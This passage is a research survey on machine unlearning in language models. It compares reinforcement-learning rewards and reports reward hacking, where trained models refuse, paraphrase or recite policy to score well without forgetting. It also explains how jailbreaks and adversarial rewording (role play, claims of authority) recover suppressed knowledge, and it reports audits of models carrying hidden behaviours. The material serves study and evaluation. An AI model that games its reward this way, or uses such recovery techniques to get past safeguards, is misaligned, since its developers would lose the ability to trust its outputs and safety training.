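A developer who uses reinforcement learning to make a model forget Bruce Lee needs a rule for scoring its answers, and some answers will score well even though the model hasn't forgotten him. Training can make those answers more likely, which is called reward hacking. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes it as learning to please the reward model or human evaluators instead of pursuing the true goal. Unlearning is especially prone to reward hacking because a refusal, a vague paraphrase or a change of subject can look like forgetting.

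### Four rewards for the same task

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained the same models with four different rewards. They used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to make them forget ten people from RWKU, including Bruce Lee, Karl Marx and Serena Williams. They also set a stricter goal than usual. If a question about the target allows a useful answer about the wider subject, the model should give that answer without revealing anything specific to the target.

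The word-list reward is PURGE's yes-or-no check for forbidden entries, with lists adapted from PURGE.

The anti-refusal reward adds a penalty for refusing. If F is the word-list reward and N is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is not a refusal, then

reward = 0.4F + 0.6NF

An answer with a listed word gets 0, a refusal without one gets about 0.4, and any other answer without one gets about 1.

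The rubric reward is meant to capture the stricter goal. The classifier first gives refusals a 0, and a language model then scores the remaining answers. It gives 0 to answers that reveal facts about the target or help reconstruct them, 0.1 to answers organised around the target, and at most 0.2 to boilerplate or filler. The rest get 0.4 if they aren't useful, 0.6 if they are useful but off topic, and 1 if they are useful and on the broader topic.

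The refusal reward is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is a refusal. Balbastre and colleagues included it for contrast.

### One question under all four rewards

One of the training questions asks which martial arts style Bruce Lee created and how his contributions extended into entertainment. The style is Jeet Kune Do. Suppose the word list contains his name and the name of the style, and the model samples five answers. With the classifier's estimates rounded to 0 or 1, the rewards are:

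| Answer | Word list | Anti-refusal | Rubric | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Bruce Lee and Jeet Kune Do | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Describes the style and his films without a listed word | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Recites AI policy in words the classifier doesn't recognise as a refusal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains how martial arts in general reached the cinema | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

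With the word-list reward, the mean is 0.8 and the spread is 0.4, so the four answers without a listed word each get an advantage of +0.5, including the one that describes the style. With the rubric, the general answer gets +2 and the other four get −0.5 each.

The word-list reward gives those four answers equal scores. According to the formula for the best policy, answers with equal rewards tend to keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. The same reward can therefore train one model to refuse and another to leak the knowledge in paraphrase, depending on which answers each model was already more likely to give.

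### Reinforcement learning needs something to reinforce

In this example, one of the five answers happened to be the general one. An ordinary chat model rarely gives such an answer, because it is far more likely to answer the question directly. If all eight sampled answers reveal the style, the rubric gives each of them 0 and the reward changes nothing. A reward can only reinforce answers that the current model samples at least occasionally, which Balbastre and colleagues call a limit of policy support.

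The KL penalty is too weak to keep the model from learning a rare rewarded answer. With its strength β set to 0.04, the best policy multiplies the odds of a reward-1 answer against a reward-0 answer by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so even a one-in-a-million answer would come to dominate. But only about one in 125,000 groups of eight answers would contain it, and the runs lasted at most 150 steps.

Balbastre and colleagues stopped a run early if rewards differed within 5% or fewer of the groups during the first pass over the data. When training with the rubric began from the original chat model, runs for five of the ten targets passed this check at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion, one at 3 billion and none at 7 billion. Even the 3-billion-parameter model that passed still revealed facts about its target in 98% of its answers to new questions. In pilot runs with the word-list reward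 on the two larger models, sampling 16 or 32 answers per question instead of eight did not solve the problem.

All 160 runs that began from a supervised warm start got past the check. This warm start taught the model to give general answers, whereas RULE's teaches refusals. A language model wrote these answers for about a tenth of the questions on each target, with instructions to treat the target and every distinctive detail in the question as forbidden. The warm start ended once more than 10% of the sampled answers from the model being trained earned the full rubric reward. At a rate of 10%, about 57% of groups of eight answers contain at least one that earns full reward, which gives GRPO something to reinforce.

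The warm start alone removed very little. When the original 7-billion-parameter model gave its most probable answer to each new question, every answer revealed facts about the target. After the warm start, 97.5% still did. The warm start had made general answers common enough to sample, but direct answers were still the most likely.

It also favored the rubric, because its examples and stopping rule were both designed around the answers the rubric rewards. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore doesn't show the rubric would do better from a neutral starting point.

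Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, reward models that handle both images and text for using a broader term in place of the forgotten one, such as "animal" for "dog". They prove that this makes the model less likely to name objects that aren't in the picture, but their proof also assumes that the starting model already gives the broader terms some probability.

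### What the four rewards produced

Balbastre and colleagues tested the trained models with 60 new questions about each target. A different language model from the one used in training labelled the answers and could give each answer several labels. The table shows the median share across the ten targets for the 7-billion-parameter model. All four trained versions began from the warm start. The last column gives the change in the RWKU forget score, where a larger fall is supposed to mean more forgetting.

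| Training | Reveals facts about the target | Useful on the broader topic | Refuses or avoids | Change in RWKU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.000 | – |
| Warm start only | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.035 |
| Word list | 0.500 | 0.958 | 0.183 | −0.164 |
| Anti-refusal | 0.367 | 0.975 | 0.458 | −0.194 |
| Rubric | 0.017 | 0.983 | 0.775 | −0.136 |
| Refusal | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.950 | −0.036 |

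After training with the word list, the model still revealed facts about the target in half its answers. Loopholes in the list don't account for all of this, because 35% of answers still mentioned the target by name or by a recognisable variant of it. The results also varied a lot between the people targeted, with the middle half ranging from 0.138 to 0.621.

The smallest model responded to the word list very differently, refusing or avoiding 98% of the questions and revealing facts in only 2.5% of its answers. It had already been refusing or avoiding 40% of the questions after the warm start, while the 7-billion-parameter model had refused none. This fits the prediction that a reward which scores several behaviours equally will amplify whichever one the model already favours.

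With the rubric, the 7-billion-parameter model revealed facts in 1.7% of its answers. It scored 0.775 for refusing or avoiding, but that label also covers changes of topic, which the rubric rewards, so the score is not necessarily a sign of failure. The rubric has an advantage in this test because its first criterion and the test's label for revealing facts measure nearly the same thing.

Answers also don't have to be true to score well on the rubric. One answer to the Bruce Lee question earned the full reward by discussing taekwondo and Hollywood, although it named *The Karate Kid* twice in one list of films and broke off mid-sentence. On TriviaQA, a general trivia test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.428 after the warm start and 0.328 after training with the rubric. At every model size, the rubric led to the lowest trivia score of the four rewards. Training a model to avoid specific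 answers about one person may make it less willing or less able to give specific answers about other subjects.

The classifier's errors also created loopholes in the reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the anti-refusal reward answered a question about Karl Marx with several paragraphs about its programming and an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security". The classifier did not recognise this as a refusal. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to refuse answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting technique with "This method is transformative", which the classifier labelled a refusal.

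### Why similar benchmark scores hid different behaviour

On RWKU, the word list appears to have made the 7-billion-parameter model forget slightly more than the rubric did. But when answering new questions, the model trained with the word list revealed facts roughly 30 times as often as the one trained with the rubric. The problem is even clearer in the 3-billion-parameter models. The forget score fell by 0.217 with the anti-refusal reward and by 0.218 with the rubric, but the model trained with the anti-refusal reward revealed facts in 45% of its answers, while the model trained with the rubric did so in 1.7%.

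RWKU's forget score measures only overlap with the correct wording, so it doesn't distinguish a refusal from a wrong name or a general discussion of martial arts. Its test items also differ in format from the training questions and the new questions, which were mostly open-ended. A model can learn to avoid a topic in one format and still answer questions about it in another, which may be why training with the refusal reward barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's RWKU score.

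The test with new questions is also limited, because it checked only the model's most probable answer to each one. Balbastre and colleagues warn that a model which passes may still reveal the facts when its answers are sampled at random. They also note that they did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

### More detailed rewards

PURGE's yes-or-no reward gives 0 to an answer with one forbidden entry and also to an answer with ten. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared it with two rewards that distinguish degrees of failure. The exponential reward depends on m, the number of times forbidden entries appear in the answer:

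reward = exp(−m/τ)

The constant τ sets how fast the reward falls as matches increase. The best of the six values tested was 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.135 for one match and 0.018 for two.

The other reward is based on PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. This reward links forbidden entries with similar meanings and weights each by how closely it is connected to the target. For Stephen King, *The Shining* and *The Stand* rank near the top. The reward is 1 minus the total weight of the entries that appear, with a minimum of 0. Answers that the exponential reward would score the same can get different scores here. For example, an answer with two central entries weighted 0.9 each gets 0, while one with two minor entries weighted 0.1 each gets 0.8.

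Zaradoukas and colleagues trained Phi-3 Mini to forget 20 people from RWKU. After 100 steps, the best version of the PageRank reward had lowered the forget score by 25.2%, compared with 13.3% for the yes-or-no reward. The PageRank version reached a 37.1% reduction after 500 steps, while the yes-or-no reward took 1,500. The final results were much closer, at 40.2% for PageRank and 37.1% for the yes-or-no reward, and scores varied widely between people. The exponential reward finished slightly behind the yes-or-no reward on all three kinds of question, although the researchers write in their summary that both new rewards consistently outperform the yes-or-no reward. All three rewards did similar damage to neighbouring facts.

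PURGE's own reward worked much better here than in the original paper, lowering the score on direct questions by about a third (from 0.539 to 0.365) rather than about a fifth.

Graded rewards help most when every sampled answer contains a forbidden entry. The yes-or-no reward then gives all eight answers 0, but a graded reward can still score an answer with two forbidden entries higher than one with five. This eases the support problem, because the model only has to sample a less revealing answer for training to build on.

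Zaradoukas and colleagues also argue that graded rewards keep providing a signal late in training, but this holds only while some of the eight answers still contain forbidden entries. Once none do, all three rewards equal 1 for every answer and the signal disappears, as before.

The paper describes a trade-off between how fast a reward trains the model and how many assumptions it relies on. The yes-or-no reward assumes only that the list is right. The PageRank reward also assumes that entries closest in meaning to the target's name matter most. That seems reasonable for a novelist's books, but a private person's home address might get a low weight, so revealing it would lower the model's reward only slightly. The results also depend on how the weights are spread. With all the weight on a single entry, the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only to 0.467, compared with 0.346 for the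 best version and 0.372 for the yes-or-no reward.

A more detailed reward can also add noise. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so it can turn a tiny, meaningless difference into a large advantage. To avoid this, Balbastre and colleagues rounded their classifier's scores to two decimal places.

### What a reward for removal would have to measure

All these rewards depend only on the text of an answer, so a model that withholds knowledge can get the same reward as one that has lost it. Zaradoukas and colleagues include this restriction to text in their definition of a verifiable reward, which may use only the counts of forbidden entries and public information such as how similar two words are.

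*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rewarding removal. Its method, DareU, rewards answers that can't be traced to the data the model should forget. A classifier trained on everyone's data estimates whose data an answer came from. For one question about a fictional author, the original model's correct answer scored 0.9998, and a retrained model's invented book title scored 0.006. Repeated gibberish scored 0.28, so, unlike gradient ascent, DareU rewards a sensible wrong answer more than a collapsed model's output.

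But the classifier also receives only text. Lu and colleagues tested whether the model's word probabilities still showed that it had trained on the scientific abstracts it was meant to forget. A score of 0.5 would mean the test did no better than chance. The original model scored 0.911, the model trained with DareU 0.880 and a retrained model 0.580. DareU made the model's answers match the forgotten abstracts less closely, but most of the evidence of training remained.

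The flattening term in KARU, from *What Should LLMs Forget*, covers slightly more than the sampled text, but it still acts only on output probabilities. A model can have flat output probabilities while its internal state contains the fact.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) distinguishes hiding a feature from removing it in a small artificial network that compresses and reconstructs a set of features. Training can make the output for one feature small while another readout can still detect the feature from the network's internal state. Training can also weaken the feature's contribution inside the network, which is a separate outcome. To favour removing a fact over just not stating it, a reward would have to measure what remains inside the model, for example by checking whether a probe can still detect the fact or whether brief retraining restores it.

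GRPO can't easily use such a measurement because it compares eight answers that the same weights gave to the same prompt. A probe of the model's internal state at the end of the prompt would give the same result for all eight, and so would a retraining test. Subtracting the group average would then cancel the measurement. A developer would have to compare different versions of the weights instead, or train directly on the internal state, as RMU does.

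Another option is to keep a reward based on text but limit which weights it can change. Jia and colleagues freeze the part of their model that writes text and train only the part that processes images. The text-writing part then can't learn to avoid a word, so the model has to earn the reward by changing how it represents the image. This makes removal of the knowledge more likely, but the reward still depends only on which words appear. None of the rewards described here measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

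## What the training changes inside the model

Researchers compare a model's weights and activations before and after training to tell whether the training removed a fact or only stopped the model from outputting it. They first studied safety training in general, where the unwanted content is toxic text or help with making weapons, and have more recently studied models that have undergone unlearning.

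### Safety training as a sorting step

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, because whether a request is harmful depends on both. Designing a bomb is harmful, for example, but designing a bicycle isn't, and explaining the history of bombs usually isn't either. The models first learned to carry out every task, and safety training then taught them to give a blank output for the unsafe combinations. Jain and colleagues compared three methods of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and an unlearning loss that made the safe answer more probable and the unsafe one less probable.

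All three made small changes to the feed-forward weights, which pushed unsafe inputs towards the null space of those weights. The null space of a matrix W is the set of inputs x for which Wx = 0. As a toy example, suppose W takes two numbers and outputs only the first. If training changes an unsafe input from (3, 0) to (0, 3), the output drops from 3 to 0, although W is unchanged.

The models came to represent safe and unsafe inputs as two separate clusters. Jain and colleagues also ran matching tests on Llama models. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, produced activations close to those of safe inputs. The small change made by that training therefore didn't take effect, and the model carried out the unsafe task as it had learned to.

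This resembles the separate cluster that Ren and colleagues described for forgotten questions about fictional authors. In both cases the model seems to have learned to recognise a kind of input and treat it differently. The parallel is only suggestive, because the artificial models were withholding a skill rather than a fact.

### A detour around toxic text

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied how DPO reduced toxic output in GPT-2 medium. Some neurons in the original model had output vectors that made toxic words more likely. After DPO the model rarely wrote toxic text, but these vectors had barely changed. Instead, small weight changes across many layers had shifted the model's running state so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Making those neurons easier to activate brought the toxic text back, so DPO had bypassed what the model learned in pretraining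 without deleting it.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared activations in models with and without safety training to find the neurons that produce safe behaviour. It identified about 5% of neurons as "safety neurons". Copying only these neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the other one restored more than 90% of the safety performance. The effect held across different sets of harmful prompts.

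Many of the same neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but with different activation patterns. The study offers this as an explanation for the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that often comes with safety training. Unlearning could also make a model less useful if the neurons that help it decline one question also help it answer another.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* reached a different result. The safety neurons it identified make up less than 1% of all parameters, differ between languages and lie mostly in attention layers. The two studies used different search methods and, as with causal tracing, the method affects which components appear important. They may therefore have found different parts of the same mechanism.

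### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Does reinforcement learning change a model in the same way? Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this stage. They counted DPO and similar preference losses as reinforcement learning too. In every case, most of the weights stayed the same:

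| Training | Resulting model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Several models | 6–15% |

To test whether the changed weights were enough on their own, the team repeated a DPO run but let training adjust only the weights that had changed the first time. This produced nearly the same model. 94% of its weights matched those from the full run to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. It also did as well as the fully trained model or better on the benchmarks.

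The 18.6% of weights that DPO changed in the 8-billion-parameter model amount to about 1.5 billion numbers, spread across nearly every weight matrix of every layer, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily find the place where a skill or fact is stored. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had about 60% of their changed weights in common, compared with 37% expected by chance. Runs with different training data or different algorithms also overlapped more than expected by chance. Which weights change therefore seems to depend partly on the model, whatever the training is about.

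The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured were also nearly full-rank, with more than 99% of the maximum rank. A low-rank update can move a layer's output in only a few directions. A developer could not undo a nearly full-rank update by finding and removing a few directions in weight space.

Rounding may account for some of the unchanged weights. The models store each weight in a format with only two or three significant digits. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so a much smaller change is lost to rounding. Reinforcement learning may therefore slightly adjust many weights, but only the larger adjustments appear in the published model.

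Mukherjee and colleagues think the updates are sparse mainly because the training answers resemble what the model would already write. In GRPO, the model writes the answers itself. DPO uses prepared answers, but developers often fine-tune the model on the same data first. Supervised training on the model's own answers, with the bad ones filtered out, also produced sparse updates. The KL penalty had little effect on sparsity.

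For unlearning, this suggests that the starting point matters as much as the algorithm. RULE begins with supervised refusal tuning, which may change most of the weights before GRPO starts, while PURGE uses reinforcement learning from the start. Mukherjee and colleagues studied models trained for mathematics, reasoning and general helpfulness, so the same measurements on unlearned models could give different results.

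### Why training on its own answers disturbs a model less

Further training on one task often makes a model worse at others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes less of this unintended forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even when both perform similarly on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. On-policy reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has just sampled. It tends towards solutions that stay closest to the original model, out of the many that would succeed at the task.

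For a single prompt with a yes-or-no reward, it is possible to work out what the closest solution is. Let q(y) be the original model's probability for answer y, and let q(S) be the total probability it gives to S, the set of answers that earn the reward. Let q_S be the original distribution restricted to those answers and rescaled, so that q_S(y) = q(y)/q(S). For any policy π that gives only rewarded answers,

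KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖q_S) − log q(S)

The last term is fixed, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when π equals q_S. The closest successful policy is therefore the original model with the unrewarded answers removed. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the same result as the penalty's strength β approaches zero.

In the earlier example, the original model names Stephen King with probability 0.90, names a wrong author with probability 0.05 and refuses with probability 0.05. If avoiding the name earns the reward, q(S) is 0.10. The closest policy refuses half the time and names a wrong author half the time, and its divergence from the original model is −log 0.10 ≈ 2.3. Supervised training towards one fixed refusal sentence can require a much larger change. If the original model would write that exact sentence once in 10,000 answers, the divergence is −log 0.0001 ≈ 9.2.

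*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple classification model to explain a related difference. Supervised examples teach the model both which answer is correct and which of several equivalent outputs to use for it. Learning the preferred wording can shift the boundary between answers and make the model wrong on inputs it used to classify correctly, even if every training example is correct. Rewarding all correct wordings equally avoids this problem under idealised conditions. The theory covers only a linear model that outputs a single token, but it offers another reason why training towards a fixed refusal might do unnecessary damage.

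Other work mostly supports the pattern. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning and found almost no loss in their ability to follow instructions. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out a particular computation, rather than benchmark scores. It cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning often modifies existing mechanisms rather than replacing them.

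### A precise method may be poor at erasing

Developers who want to keep a model's other abilities have good reason to prefer the method that disturbs them least, but causing less disturbance may be a disadvantage when the goal is to remove knowledge.

The policy closest to the original model that avoids Stephen King's name removes only the answers that contain it. Removing the fact itself would probably also change answers to questions that weren't in the training, such as which novelists set their books in Maine, because they depend on the same knowledge. If suppressing the name already earns the full reward, a method that tends towards the smallest sufficient change is likely to leave those answers as they are.

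This is an inference, because none of these comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised training tested whether facts could be recovered after training a model to forget them. A small change could also be effective. Shone and Dunlap made a model get individual facts wrong by changing at most a few hundred neurons, so a precise method might remove a fact with little other damage if it happened to change the right neurons, though the reward does not specifically favor changing those neurons.

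PURGE's trained model stayed close to the original but forgot little, which is consistent with the inference but doesn't test it. Longer training might have changed that. KARU's results are harder to reconcile with the inference, since it damaged neighbouring facts about as much as NPO did. The advantage of reinforcement learning in ordinary training may not extend to knowledge that closely resembles the target.

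A direct test would be to train one model with GRPO and another with NPO on the same forget set until both gave equally few correct answers, then run the same recovery tests on each.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The second part of Shone and Dunlap's neuron study, from November 2026, is the most detailed look inside unlearned models so far. It compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning.

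They first tried this on models with known hidden behaviours. According to 新智元, they collected 68 sets of add-on weights for language models: 58 chosen because they introduced a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a way of gaming a reward, and ten clean controls. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. These models resemble one in which training has suppressed knowledge, because the word has to be in the weights for the hints to work.

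Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, without a description of their training. With access only to the audited model's outputs, it identified the behaviour correctly in 40% of audits. This rose to 61% when it could also push the audited model further in the direction that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75% when the neuron readings were added. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, this time using a description of the training.

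Neuron readings seem to help because fine-tuning reuses neurons whose roles were already set in pretraining, so an auditor can interpret a change in a neuron's activity from what that neuron did before. If suppression also works this way, comparing the model with the original should show which existing functions suppression has strengthened or weakened.

### Twenty-three unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap then examined public models that other teams had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. On the usual test, in which the model picks A, B, C or D, some of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

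The second test dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model can fail the first test and pass the second if training has damaged its ability to match an answer to its letter but has not removed its preference for that answer.

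The second test can't prove by itself that the knowledge survived. Some right answers may sound more plausible than the alternatives, and the questions the original model got right probably include more of these than usual. A model retrained without the hazardous text might therefore also score well above 25% on those questions. WMDP has no such model to test, so it is unclear how far above 25% the score would be.

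The stronger evidence comes from interventions inside the models. These suggest two ways in which training lowered the scores.

### Scrambling the topic

With the first group of methods, cybersecurity text becomes a trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation, and the model can no longer use its stored knowledge. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that training has tied to a particular kind of input. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary multiple-choice test belong to this group.

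This kind of suppression can generalise widely, because a model that recognises the whole topic will fail on most questions about it, while one that learned only to avoid certain sentences might still answer a reworded question. Failure on a wide range of new questions usually counts as evidence that a method works, but here it may only show that any question on the topic triggers the suppression.

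*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a short project from 2024, had already found much the same in RMU, which disturbs the model's internal state by design. It describes the method as filling the running state with "junk". A simple intervention to remove this junk mostly restored coherent answers and brought back a significant proportion of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. The rest may have been lost, or the intervention may have failed to remove all the junk.

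Shone and Dunlap also found that unlearning shifts a model's internal state in a common direction when it reads cybersecurity questions. They removed only that shift from models trained with the K-FADE and CUT methods. The share of questions on which the right answer ranked first then rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 新智元.

One direction is far too little to contain the answers to hundreds of separate questions, so the intervention must have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights. This is the clearest evidence of suppression in the audit.

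*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result across languages. It estimates the effect of unlearning by comparing the model's internal state at each layer before and after unlearning, using the same inputs. Counteracting that effect recovered part of the forgotten knowledge, while random changes recovered much less. The estimate came only from English text, but the intervention also worked in the other languages tested, especially Chinese. The paper reports recovery at the most effective strength for each intervention, so its figures describe the worst case for unlearning.

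### Holding the answer back near the output

With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand further training), by contrast, the right answer seemed to form partway through the model's layers, and later layers then suppressed it. 新智元 reports that training raised the activations of certain neurons to between 3 and 50 times their former level, and to hundreds of times with TAR. These neurons were already active on all kinds of text before the training.

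This would explain some of the damage that gradient ascent does. A neuron that responds to every text adds its output vector to every answer, so amplifying it fifty-fold affects far more than cybersecurity. This large, constant addition could also outweigh smaller differences between possible next words. That fits the repetitive output of the models that collapsed under gradient ascent on TOFU, although the audit didn't examine those models.

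The pattern also fits how these losses work. They penalise the probability of an answer, and the last layers affect that probability most directly. Training can lower the loss by changing those layers, without changing the earlier steps that look up the fact. NPO's updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely, so they may become too small before training reaches the stored knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* had described this possibility in theory.

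In several models, resetting a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers top-ranked again. On its own, this is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived than removing a single direction, because the reset restores part of the original model. A single fact usually depends on dozens of neurons or more, so the reset neurons could carry part of one fact, but they are unlikely to carry the answers to many unrelated questions.

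### Were any of the models closer to removal?

Nine of the 23 models did not rank the right answer first on most of the questions they had known, but not all nine should be counted as cases of removal. The K-FADE and CUT models appear to be among them, since their starting figures of 32% to 47% are below half, yet most of their right answers returned once the researchers removed the common shift. So 14 is better read as the minimum number of models that still held much of the knowledge.

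Shone and Dunlap conclude that "most" of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge, so some may remove it. 新智元's account of the audit doesn't name any method that did. Low scores on both tests would be stronger evidence of removal, but they could also mean that training had disrupted the model's processing so much that neither test worked.

That account also does not mention any model trained to forget with reinforcement learning. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all train on a fixed set of texts or answers, and the account does not name RULE, PURGE or KARU. GRPO also changes the probabilities of answers, so it could plausibly suppress facts near the output. But its updates are smaller and come from the model's own answers, and they might produce a refusal mechanism more like the one Jain and colleagues found. Running the same neuron comparison on a model trained with RULE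 or PURGE would help settle the question.

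## Tests of whether the forgotten knowledge can be recovered

Comparing neurons before and after unlearning requires the original model and a lot of analysis. More often, researchers try to recover the forgotten facts from the unlearned model by rewording the questions, intervening in the model's internal state, or training it a little further.

If the model then gives a forgotten answer, the fact was still in its weights, unless the answer came from somewhere else. The test itself may have supplied it. The model may also have guessed, or worked the answer out from knowledge it was meant to keep. To rule all of this out, researchers would have to run the same test on a model that never learned the fact:

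evidence of leftover knowledge = unlearned model's score after the test − never-taught model's score after the same test

Few studies include such a control, because it usually requires training a second model from scratch. Studies without one need another reason to think that the answer came from the weights.

A failed attempt at recovery is harder to interpret, because the attempt may have been too weak, or unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned the hazardous topics in WMDP. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the others regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed, so their low recovery doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge was gone.

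### Rewording the questions

Rewording needs no access to the weights, so it shows what a determined user of a deployed model could get out of it. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, ran a test of this kind at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. The paper appeared in August, and Microsoft Research presented the results in November in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

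The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 fictional authors in TOFU, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. A second language model wrote adversarial versions of the 40 questions about those two authors, in eight styles that included role play, claims of authority and sentences to complete. It rewrote the versions that failed and tried again. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

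| Method | Match with a retrained model (1 is best) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

On TOFU's usual statistical comparison, the SimNPO model was almost indistinguishable from a model never trained on the two authors. Yet three quarters of the attacks on it succeeded, only 13 percentage points fewer than on the model before unlearning.

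These percentages are not the share of facts that the attacks recovered. One person checked ten of the responses by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. In two of the other three, the model had given a plausible but false answer that the judge counted as a leak. The third was a real leak that scored 0.19, just under the threshold. A model retrained without the two authors would also give plausible false answers, so the judge would presumably count some attacks on it as successes too. Gupta and colleagues compare their results only with the original model's, not a retrained model's, so the size of this effect is unknown.

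A correct answer could also be a guess. In the paper's showcase example, the SimNPO model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model that had never read his biography might well guess that from his name.

Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the successes. If it did, the same easy questions should leak answers under every method, but the judge's scores for the same prompts were only weakly correlated between methods (from −0.02 to 0.29). A lenient judge is harder to rule out. The paper's "direct" style succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, about as often as the more elaborate styles, so clever wording may matter less here than the difference between the two measures. TOFU's measure compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, while the judge scores the text the model writes.

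The team also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without adversarial wording. Only 33 of 1,116 answers leaked, or 2.95%. German had the highest rate, at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. This low rate doesn't establish that the knowledge can't be recovered by asking in another language, because an answer counted as a leak only if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. If the references were in English, an answer in Hindi would hardly overlap with them however much it revealed. All the answers came from the four unlearned models, so there is no figure for the original model, which might have scored low too. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing this rate directly with the rates from adversarial prompts.

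The study covers one small model and two invented people. It is good evidence that a model can score high on TOFU's standard comparison and still reveal facts it was meant to forget when questioned, but much weaker evidence about how much knowledge each method left behind.

### Looking inside the model

Interventions in the model's internal state can give stronger evidence, because they don't have to mention the answer. Shankar and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and others on the biology questions in WMDP. Removing certain directions from an unlearned model's internal state raised its accuracy to 64.7%, compared with the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. The intervention didn't change the weights, so they must still have contained the answers, as they did in several of the models in Anthropic's audit. Łucki and colleagues concluded that current unlearning is not meaningfully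 more robust than ordinary safety training.

An internal test shows much less when it finds nothing than when it finds the knowledge. For example, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes do poorly on models trained with RMU, although other attacks can still extract the knowledge. A probe reads only the activations, which RMU scrambles.

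Researchers can also inspect the weights directly. Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, translate parameters into the words they make more likely. They use this to find vectors in the weights that represent a particular concept, then check whether unlearning has changed them. This depends on finding the right vectors, and a developer could train a model to pass the check. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* avoids the search by using two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read the stored knowledge straight from the weights, which nobody can yet do with a large language model. In these small networks, researchers can see whether a method has removed a concept or only inhibited it, then test how easily fine-tuning brings it back.

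### Training on some facts and testing on others

Further training is the most powerful of these tests, and the easiest to get wrong. The simplest version trains the unlearned model on the forgotten material again and measures how fast its accuracy returns. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model that had unlearned WMDP's biology topics with NPO went from 26% to 51% on the test questions after three passes over samples from the forget set. But a model that never knew the material would also learn from this training, so without one for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a fast recovery means the knowledge was still there.

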